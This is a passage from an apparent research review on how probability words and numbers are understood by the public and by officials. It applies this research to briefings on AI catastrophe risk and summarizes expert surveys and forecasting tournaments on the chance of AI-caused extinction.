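Wintle and colleagues applied both versions to answers from about 800 members of the public. The resulting scale was fairly close to the US one except at the ends, where people gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official 1–5% and "almost certainly" a lower one than the official 95–99%. This limits the method's use for AI catastrophe, because many published estimates fall at the low end. If an adviser described a 0.38% chance of extinction as "almost no chance", many readers would imagine a risk at least ten times as large. A scale built from ordinary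 usage can fix this only if people already reserve a phrase for such small probabilities.

### Severity and base rates

Readers also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how AI models express uncertainty, summarizes older experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. A "good chance" of rain sounds more probable in London than in Cairo. Among equally common events, people took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the consequences were more severe.

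The severity of AI extinction should raise the probability readers infer, and the lack of any precedent should lower it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

Readers also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey of American adults, found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 1%, but the median was about 15%. If people adjust a word towards what they already expect, readers with low and high estimates will take different messages from the same briefing. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites research finding that language models similarly give a phrase a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. If a staff member asks a chatbot what "unlikely" means in a report on AI risk, the model's prior beliefs about AI may affect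 the answer.

Numbers do not completely remove the problem. Collins and Mandel note that how people interpret low percentages depends on the base rate they have in mind. A 10% chance of rain sounds small, while a 10% chance of human extinction sounds enormous to someone who expected a figure near zero. This is a smaller problem than disagreement over what a word means, because readers in both cases have understood the number.

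### "Likely" as the most probable outcome

All three official scales treat "likely" as a probability above one half. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, found that people often use the word differently when there are many possible outcomes. In six studies, 2,228 participants looked at graphs of quantities such as the cost of a building project and decided which outcomes were "likely".

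In the first study, 220 people in Britain and Ireland read about a Norwegian road with an expected cost of £110 million. Some saw a bell-shaped curve of possible costs and completed the sentence "likely costs will be between…", while others did the same for "most likely costs". The average answers were almost identical, at £87–132 million and £91–136 million, although on a strict reading the likely range should cover well over half of the possibilities and the most likely range could be very narrow. Across the six studies, participants called the middle of the distribution "likely" even when its probability was small, and then overestimated that probability.

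An AI report might give one scenario a 35% chance and three others about 20% each. A reader may call the first scenario "likely" and then remember it as something that will probably happen, even though there is a 65% chance that it won't. The writer can prevent this by calling it "the most likely of the four, at about 35%".

Teigen and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people saw that a set of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People thought it most natural to call 3.5 hours "possible" and 4 hours, longer than any battery had lasted, "unlikely". So people use "unlikely" for things that have never happened, even though they translate it as roughly 20% when asked for a number. An official who hears that an AI takeover is "unlikely" may think the evidence doesn't support the idea.

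### The direction of a phrase

Phrases that readers take to mean similar probabilities can still differ in whether they make readers think of reasons for or against an event. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this, with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 people in Britain read that a flood was "unlikely", or that there was "a small probability" or "a small possibility" of one. On average, they took each phrase to mean a probability between 15% and 19%. They then chose a reason to complete the sentence. After "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 43% after "a small probability" and 21% after "a small possibility".

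Psychologists call this the directionality of a phrase. "Unlikely" is negative because it makes people think of reasons the event might not happen, and "a small probability" is positive because it makes them think of reasons it might. A phrase can be negative without containing a negation. For example, Juanchich and colleagues class "the chance is small" as negative and "a small chance" as positive.

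A phrase's direction can also affect what people do. The same paper describes an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". In a medical study that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Other participants gave the two phrases the same probability.

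The new finding in the 2025 experiments was that participants inferred disagreement more often from "unlikely" than from "a small probability". They imagined a television discussion in which one climate scientist said that a temperature rise of 3°C was "unlikely". In the first experiment, 53% thought this scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist spoke of "a small probability" instead. This may be because people often say "that's unlikely" in ordinary conversation to contradict someone.

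A later experiment removed the discussion and attributed the forecast to the IPCC. The 802 participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with the forecast, and said whether it made them think about the warming happening or not happening.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists out of 100 who would agree (mean) | Readers who thought about it happening |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
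| "a small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| "a 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| "likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range had a similar effect to the positive phrase, so numbers are not neutral in this respect. Readers' concern about climate change was about the same for all four wordings, but in a further experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" produced more concern than "unlikely". The effect on perceived agreement was smaller or absent when the forecast exceeded what participants already expected.

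That last result makes it hard to predict how the choice of phrase would affect readers of AI forecasts. Many people would find a forecast of human extinction far more extreme than they expected, so the phrase used might barely change how much agreement they perceive. Juanchich and colleagues say the effects still need to be tested on policymakers.

They recommend positive phrases, such as "there is a small probability", for low-probability outcomes that have scientific evidence behind them, because "unlikely" can wrongly suggest that experts disagree. Experts do disagree about AI, as the 250-fold gap between Lohn's two groups shows. "There is a small probability of an AI takeover" could therefore leave an official wrongly believing that experts broadly agree on the figure. An adviser who uses the positive phrase should also say how much the experts disagree.

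### The case for words

Words do have some advantages. Budescu and colleagues acknowledge that a vague phrase can cover differences among a report's authors and signal that no single number captures what they know. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* states that people's readings of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" are similar enough across studies to support a standard scale. The experiments with IPCC sentences suggest a less favorable judgment, and the inclusion of "possible" is surprising because the analysts and policy officers surveyed in 1964 agreed so little about what it meant.

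Probability words also imply advice. In two experiments, Collins and Mandel asked 258 people, and then another 601, to imagine receiving a financial adviser's forecast about a share price. Some were told that the price was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Other participants received a "likely" forecast or its numerical equivalent. Participants were then told that they had acted on the forecast and how it had turned out.

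After a low forecast, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility if the price rose, and the adviser who had said "unlikely" kept more if it fell. The format made no difference for high forecasts. The researchers' explanation is that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy and judge the adviser by whether that advice turned out to be good. In the second experiment, people who received words found the implied advice clearer than the probability, and people who received numbers found the reverse.

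A minister with little time may well want advice. But if an adviser calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely", the minister may hear a recommendation to do nothing, even if the adviser thinks a 5% chance justifies urgent action. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts separate the forecast from the advice by giving the forecast as a number and the advice as an argument. Experts may have a selfish reason to say "unlikely" instead. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, it probably won't happen, and these experiments suggest that the adviser who said "unlikely" will then look better than the one who gave the number.

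Vague words also help people persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders preferred words to numbers only 14% of the time when they earned money for accurate guesses, but this share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned money for pushing the guess up or down.

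Senders succeeded in persuading receivers, whose guesses were about 23 points higher when the sender profited from a high guess than from a low one. Telling receivers about the sender's incentive did not fully protect them. Thaler and colleagues attribute the preference for words to a wish for deniability. Someone who knows the chance is 57% may feel that "66%" would be a lie, but can defend "probable" as true. Senders with a motive to persuade also favored ranges over exact numbers, for the same reason.

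Many of those who advise governments on AI, including companies that sell it and campaigners who want to restrict it, stand to gain from how officials judge its risks. An official can make it harder for an adviser to slant an estimate by asking what number the adviser has in mind and how wide a range they would defend.

### Experiments closer to AI

No published experiment seems to have given some people an AI risk statement in words and others the same statement in numbers. The closest studies varied other things, such as the topic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Its results don't show whether an adviser should write "5%" or "a small chance".

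*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The paper attributes the high figure partly to who chose to attend. The 2021 experiment suggests another possible reason, that some people choose the middle of a scale when they do not know.

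People's estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how a survey asks for them. When 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as a percentage, their median was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of very rare events and answered in odds. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People who answer in percentages may rarely think to go below 1%, and examples of very rare events may draw people toward similarly tiny numbers, so neither figure reliably measures what the public believes. An official who reads that the public puts the risk of extinction at 5% should therefore ask how the survey collected the answers.

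## Studies of officials as judges and users of probabilities

An official who reads that an AI takeover is "unlikely" can make at least three kinds of mistake. The official may think the writer means 40% when the writer means 5%. An official who understands the 5% correctly may still give the new evidence too little weight and hold on to an earlier belief of 0.1%. Officials also make their own estimates, and may be far more certain of them than their knowledge justifies. Each mistake needs its own remedy. For example, printing a number beside the word helps a reader who misunderstood it, but not one who understood it and didn't believe it.

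Researchers have studied these failures in military officers, intelligence analysts and climate negotiators, mostly one failure at a time.

### Misreading someone else's probability

Wark's 1964 survey, which found agreement on "likely" but not on "possible", covered people who write intelligence and people who read it. The respondents were 240 analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 or marked the expression as impossible to quantify. Wark counted an expression as agreed if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one, and only 16 of the 41 met that standard.

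Both groups most often put "unlikely", one of the 16, at 20%, lower than most of the averages from experiments on the public. "Serious possibility", the phrase that had startled the State Department in 1951, failed the test, with most analysts' answers spread between 25% and 95%. "Could" and "might" also failed. The most common answer for both was 50%, which may only mean that the respondents had no idea. A policy officer of that era who read that AI "could kill all humans" might have thought the chance was about even, or thought the word gave no indication of the odds.

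Policy officers gave several of the stronger phrases a lower probability than analysts did. For example, policy officers most often read "highly likely" as 80%, while analysts most often read it as 90%. Analysts write the reports that policy officers read, so there is a small gap between what the writers mean and what the readers understand. Respondents also disagreed about the length of the "next few years", the period in which Samuel Marks of Anthropic placed the danger from AI. Of the respondents, 19% chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four, and 34% chose two to five.

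Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out that colleagues had filled in the forms together. People who objected to putting numbers on words probably did not reply, so the survey may have understated disagreement.

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, reports a smaller exercise with 23 NATO military officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability phrase, such as "It is highly unlikely that…", and wrote down the percentage they took each to mean. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the other phrases. With 23 people, the exercise can show that experienced readers disagree, but its averages would be unreliable.

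The same chapter, *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, describes how even co-workers misread each other. An analyst wrote that a cease-fire "is holding but could be broken within a week", and later said this meant a chance of about 30% that it would be broken. A colleague who had helped prepare the article thought the chance was about 80%. Both had believed they agreed while they were working on it.

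Heuer argues that vague phrases have no clear meaning, so readers interpret them to fit what they already believe. If a report says there is "little chance" of an attack on an embassy, an ambassador who expected a 1% chance and one who expected 25% will both feel confirmed, but the first will do little and the second may do a lot. Heuer recommends putting odds or a percentage range in parentheses after the phrase.

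Another remedy is to base the scale on how people already use probability words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood such scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence.

These findings probably apply to AI better than the others in this section, because briefings on AI use the same words for probability. They may even understate the problem, since Wark's respondents and the NATO officers handled intelligence as part of their jobs, whereas many of the legislators and civil servants who now receive warnings about AI have never worked with a probability scale.

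### Giving new evidence too little weight

Researchers can tell whether officials underweight evidence only if they know what the officials believed before and after seeing it. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues collected both sets of beliefs at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. They interviewed 217 policymakers, more than half of whom were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

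Each policymaker first gave the probability of four levels of warming by 2100 once countries had carried out their pledges: less than 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and more than 4°C. The interviewer then described a specific path in which emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and showed what 30 climate models predicted for it. Finally, the policymaker gave the four probabilities again, assuming that path.

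The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three charts of the models' predictions:

- a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the mean
- the same box, plus a dot for each model that fell outside it
- the same box, plus a dot for every model

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, and 61% moved towards them. Another 18% did not change any of their four answers. Most of those who moved did not move far. In their preprint, Bosetti and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of four probabilities as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The median distance between a policymaker's second set of answers and the models' forecast was 0.29, about twice the distance between the second set and the first (0.14).

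The chart with a dot for every model brought more answers close to the models' estimates than the other two charts did. Policymakers rated all three charts as equally credible, so the gain did not come from greater trust in the source. However, the full set of dots gave no advantage for warming of more than 4°C. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such a chart for AI, because that outcome was the most extreme and so the closest to a catastrophe.

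The researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had trained to play countries in a simulated climate negotiation. There were 140 students according to the published paper and 113 according to the preprint's methods section. The students started from similar beliefs but ended closer to the models, and 25% of them adopted the forecast almost exactly. Which chart they saw made no difference. A ministry that tests a chart on students or members of the public may therefore learn little about how officials will respond to it.

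The policymakers may have been harder to move because they were more confident in their first answers, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale against the students' 4. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident also gave final answers further from the models. Negotiators' final answers were further from the models than other policymakers' on average, but only among the less confident. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that some negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. An official whose government has already announced that AI risk is small, or large, could be under similar pressure.

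It is less clear that the policymakers made a mistake. The preprint calls adopting the forecast "the rational thing to do" for anyone who is not a climate scientist and has no private information about the models. The published version is milder and accepts that people who knew of disputes about the models could reasonably rely more on their own views. The second question also fixed future emissions, which the first had left open. Someone who doubted that emissions would stay constant may have let that doubt affect their second answer, which would look like resistance to the science. Officials could easily do the same with a conditional estimate of AI risk.

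The case for deferring to the evidence is even weaker for AI. The policymakers in Paris saw 30 models of a physical system that scientists had studied for decades, and no comparable set of models exists for an AI takeover. If a minister who puts the risk at 1% hears that one expert puts it at 10%, and then moves only to 2%, nobody can call that change too small without first deciding how much weight the expert's judgment deserves.

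The experiment's four temperature ranges covered every possibility, so each person's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 18% of the policymakers' did. The researchers had to rescale the rest. The students did no better, and the preprint cites similar results for doctors, lawyers and options traders. An adviser who asks officials to judge several AI scenarios should therefore collect the probabilities together and show the total.

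### Overconfidence in one's own estimates

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of officials' own judgments. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries made 63,130 judgments in surveys at four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters of the officials were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from organizations such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies.

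Participants in each survey judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. Most participants answered in percentages, while a randomly selected group chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certainly".

| Probability the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
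|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| "remote chance" | 12% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "almost certain" | 68% |

When officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. This overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups, among men and women and among soldiers and civilians. It was stronger for forecasts than for facts, though the forecasts may have been harder. Members of the public who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, so careers in national security did not seem to have helped.

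Friedman scored each judgment with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, which averages about 0.35 if 57% of such statements are true. A person who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

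The officials had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, because the statements they thought more probable were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by moving every answer closer to 50%.

The officials were also prone to false positives, too readily believing false statements. To test this, Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions. For example, half of the participants estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to about 100%, but they added up to 110% overall and exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine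 how a statement could be true than how it could be false. If the same holds for AI, an official asked only for the chance that humans lose control will give a higher figure than one also asked for the chance that they keep it.

Friedman found much the same biases in words and in numbers. The earlier *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) compared the two formats more closely. In its experiment, 208 officials judged 35 statements, and those who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. The numbers group also gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50% instead of 19. The gap in scores came mostly from the weakest judges, and among the better half of the officials it was too small to distinguish from chance. Numbers may therefore make careless judges more overconfident, but switching to words would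 not eliminate their overconfidence.

### Two minutes of training

In some of the surveys, Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes on a short text before they began. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain, and they saw a graph of the results. The 689 officials who received the text had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not.

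This is a real improvement for very little effort, but a score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 the officials would have got by answering 50% every time. Almost all of the gain (91%) came from giving less extreme answers. The officials did not get better at telling true statements from false ones. They also took the survey immediately after reading the text, so the study did not test whether the effect lasts. Longer courses have also worked. Friedman cites a set of six videos that made intelligence analysts more accurate and an hour of online training that helped volunteer forecasters.

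### Analysts who were not confident enough

Real intelligence forecasts can show the opposite bias. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit produced between 2005 and 2011. The unit had attached a number to each forecast, as in "It is very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Subject experts then established what had happened.

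The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which means they set their probabilities too close to 50%. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that a reader could correct for this by treating the unit's 75% as 90%, its 25% as 10%, and so on. The correction cut the average error in calibration from about 13 percentage points to about 5.

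About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vaguely worded to score clearly, and some other forecasts used only words such as "could" instead of a number. Counting these cases as partly or wholly uncertain made the results somewhat worse but still good. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found underconfidence. It found no sign that the analysts had done well mainly because their questions were easy.

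The two bodies of evidence are compatible because they measure different things. The officials in Friedman's study answered dozens of questions quickly, many of them outside their own field, and had nothing at stake. The Canadian analysts wrote about subjects they followed, had time to research them, and knew that senior officials would read the result. Friedman cites two smaller studies of US intelligence. One found that judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and improved over time, and the other found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

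An official therefore can't correct every estimate in the same direction. Friedman advises readers to treat a "likely" outcome as closer to 60% than 90% and an "unlikely" one as closer to 40% than 10%, and to do the same with other people's advice. Applying that rule to the Canadian reports would have made good forecasts worse, and applying it to estimates of a catastrophe would be a bigger mistake. Friedman's surveys contained so many true statements that even those the officials put at 10% were true about a third of the time. That result depends on the mix of statements in the surveys, so it doesn't justify raising a 1% estimate of human extinction to nearly 40%.

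An official needs a forecaster's record to know which way to correct the forecaster's probabilities. Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not keep such records. For AI, a ministry could start recording its advisers' short-term forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given date. Good calibration on those forecasts would be only a weak reason to trust an adviser's judgment about catastrophe, since the Canadian analysts' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

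### Whether numbers make officials more willing to act

Friedman and colleagues used the same 208 officials to test the worry that the false precision of numbers will push leaders into risky decisions. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Some saw the probabilities as words and others saw them as numbers, with 65% in place of "likely" and 80% in place of "very likely". The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for each action and for waiting for more information.

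Across all the scenarios, the officials supported action about equally with and without numbers. A second group of 199 officials each read only one version of the hostage rescue scenario. In this group, numbers reduced average support for the rescue from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. Members of the public also became more cautious when they saw numbers. The researchers conclude that precise figures encourage caution, but the clear evidence among officials comes from a single scenario.

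They do not know why numbers had this effect. Part of the reason may be that the words sounded stronger than the figures that replaced them. An older research summary they cite puts "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%, both slightly above the experiment's numbers.

The result is hard to apply to AI, because "caution" could mean opposite things. In the hostage scenario, waiting was more cautious than acting. With AI, a minister might show caution either by restricting a new model or by waiting for better evidence before restricting it. The experiment suggests that a minister who sees "5%" instead of "unlikely" may want more information before acting, but it doesn't show whether that minister would end up regulating more or less.

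Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied what officials consider besides the probability. In their experiment, 223 officials at the US National War College read scenarios that stated a probability and then described how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their view. The researchers varied all four at random. In the hostage scenario, for example, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was either 60% or 75%.

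All four pieces of information affected the officials' judgments in sensible ways. When the analysts said that further work could change their assessment, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. But when further work was unlikely to help, support for waiting averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.3 if they did not. The officials had no training in these distinctions, which a single label such as "low confidence" would have hidden.

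This is probably the most useful result here for people who write about AI. An adviser can tell an official that the evidence on loss of control is thin, that experts disagree widely, and that next year's tests may or may not settle much, and can expect the official to use each of those facts. But officials in these scenarios treated the prospect of new information as a reason for delay, so the adviser should also expect the official to wait if the tests sound promising. If waiting is itself dangerous, the adviser has to say so in the briefing.

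### What these settings can show about decisions on AI

A minister deciding on an AI law has staff, rivals, lobbyists and voters to consider, and a survey includes none of them. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge this and warn against using such experiments to predict how much support a real policy would get. Because the scenarios were identical except for one detail, a difference in the answers does show that officials noticed that detail and cared about it, but not how much it would matter in a cabinet meeting.

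Quick surveys measure intuition, but Friedman argues that first impressions matter because they influence later analysis and because leaders often decide under pressure or without reading the detailed reports. Group discussion may correct a bad first guess, or strengthen it if everyone thinks alike. Only the Canadian studies and the two smaller US ones scored analysts' real work, and those analysts advised on decisions but didn't make them. The participants in Paris were negotiating an actual treaty, but the researchers only interviewed them and did not record what they did in the negotiations.

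Most participants in the experiments on overconfidence and on willingness to act were mid-career officers, who have more experience of planning under uncertainty than a newly elected legislator. They answered questions about wars, terrorism and world politics. None of the scenarios in these studies involved AI, and neither do any of the survey questions that Friedman quotes. The results on misreading and overconfidence have appeared across so many subjects that AI is unlikely to be an exception. The results on evidence and on willingness to act each depend on details of the climate or military setting, so they are better treated as guesses about AI until someone tests them with questions about AI.

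Such a test would be quick. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per group to survey officials, process their answers and give each one a personal result. A ministry could do the same with statements about what current AI systems can do, and learn that day how well calibrated its staff are. In the same session, it could tell half of them that an AI takeover is "unlikely" and the other half that the chance is 5%, then ask everyone what they would do about it.

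## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Some of the percentages officials hear, such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", are one person's opinion. Others are the median answers of a group, usually AI researchers who filled in a survey or forecasters in a tournament. These medians depend on who answered, what outcome they were asked about and how the organizers phrased the question, even though they look more solid than one person's guess.

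### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organization, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking mostly the same questions each time. The first survey had 352 respondents. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778, partly because the organizers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

The figures people quote come from two of the questions. In one, researchers assume that AI has reached human level and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, the median for the worst outcome was 5%. In the other, they estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents in 2023 gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

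The second figure also covers outcomes in which humans survive under the permanent control of AI systems, and neither question, as worded here, sets a deadline. An official may still hear either result as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction".

About 20,000 researchers received invitations in 2023, and roughly 14% replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. If other skeptics declined for the same reason, the median is too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

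Researchers can also give a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were not the researchers' main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because the UCL team asked for the biggest worry rather than a probability.

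### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The 0.38% estimate for human extinction caused by AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 80 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made their forecasts in four stages, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

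The tournament asked separately about extinction and catastrophe, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the organizers. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

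The medians for extinction caused by AI were much lower for early dates:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median is 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold difference. A briefing that gives the 0.38% without the date omits information officials need to interpret it.

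These medians also hide enormous disagreement. The middle 90% of answers for 2100 from experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the AI experts disagreed even more about the near future, with answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The forecasts are also old. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lohn still cited the 0.38% in a brief for policymakers in May 2026.

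### Why the skeptical and concerned groups disagreed

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Lohn gives 25% and 0.1% for the same study, probably because participants revised their forecasts during the project. The gap between the two groups is about 170-fold with the institute's figures and 250-fold with Lohn's.

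In this study, "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a world economy below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. Even a careful paper can blur this definition. Lohn's brief calls the outcome an "existential catastrophe" in one place and "extinction" in another.

The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project, and the institute found little sign that they had misunderstood each other's arguments. Disagreement about the years up to 2030 explained less of the gap than disagreement about the longer run and about how the world generally changes.

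The concerned group and the skeptics agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics thought AI could do serious harm but doubted that it would destroy humanity this century, partly because killing everyone is hard.

The organizers chose these 22 people because they disagreed. An official can use their answers to understand the argument, but not to estimate how many experts hold each view.

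### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in 2025 to survey the same people repeatedly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median estimates, under two scenarios, of the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The panel made its estimates from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

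| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both argued that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

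In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without naming a scenario. Both fall between the estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios. The article contrasts them with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. This comparison understates the disagreement, because extinction should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

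Individual experts' uncertainty is also large. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who asked only one panel member would therefore still get an uncertain answer.

### What moves the numbers apart from belief

The definition of the outcome can matter more than the choice of experts. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The same experts put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by that date at 1% or 5%, depending on the scenario. A newspaper could call either event a catastrophe, and the smaller one comes close to SB 53's definition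 of a catastrophic risk.

The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. The survey of 912 college graduates that found a 5% chance of extinction from any cause also asked about extinction from AI, and the median answer was 2%. In the follow-up, which gave examples of rare events and asked for odds, the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal notes that at least one of these groups must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

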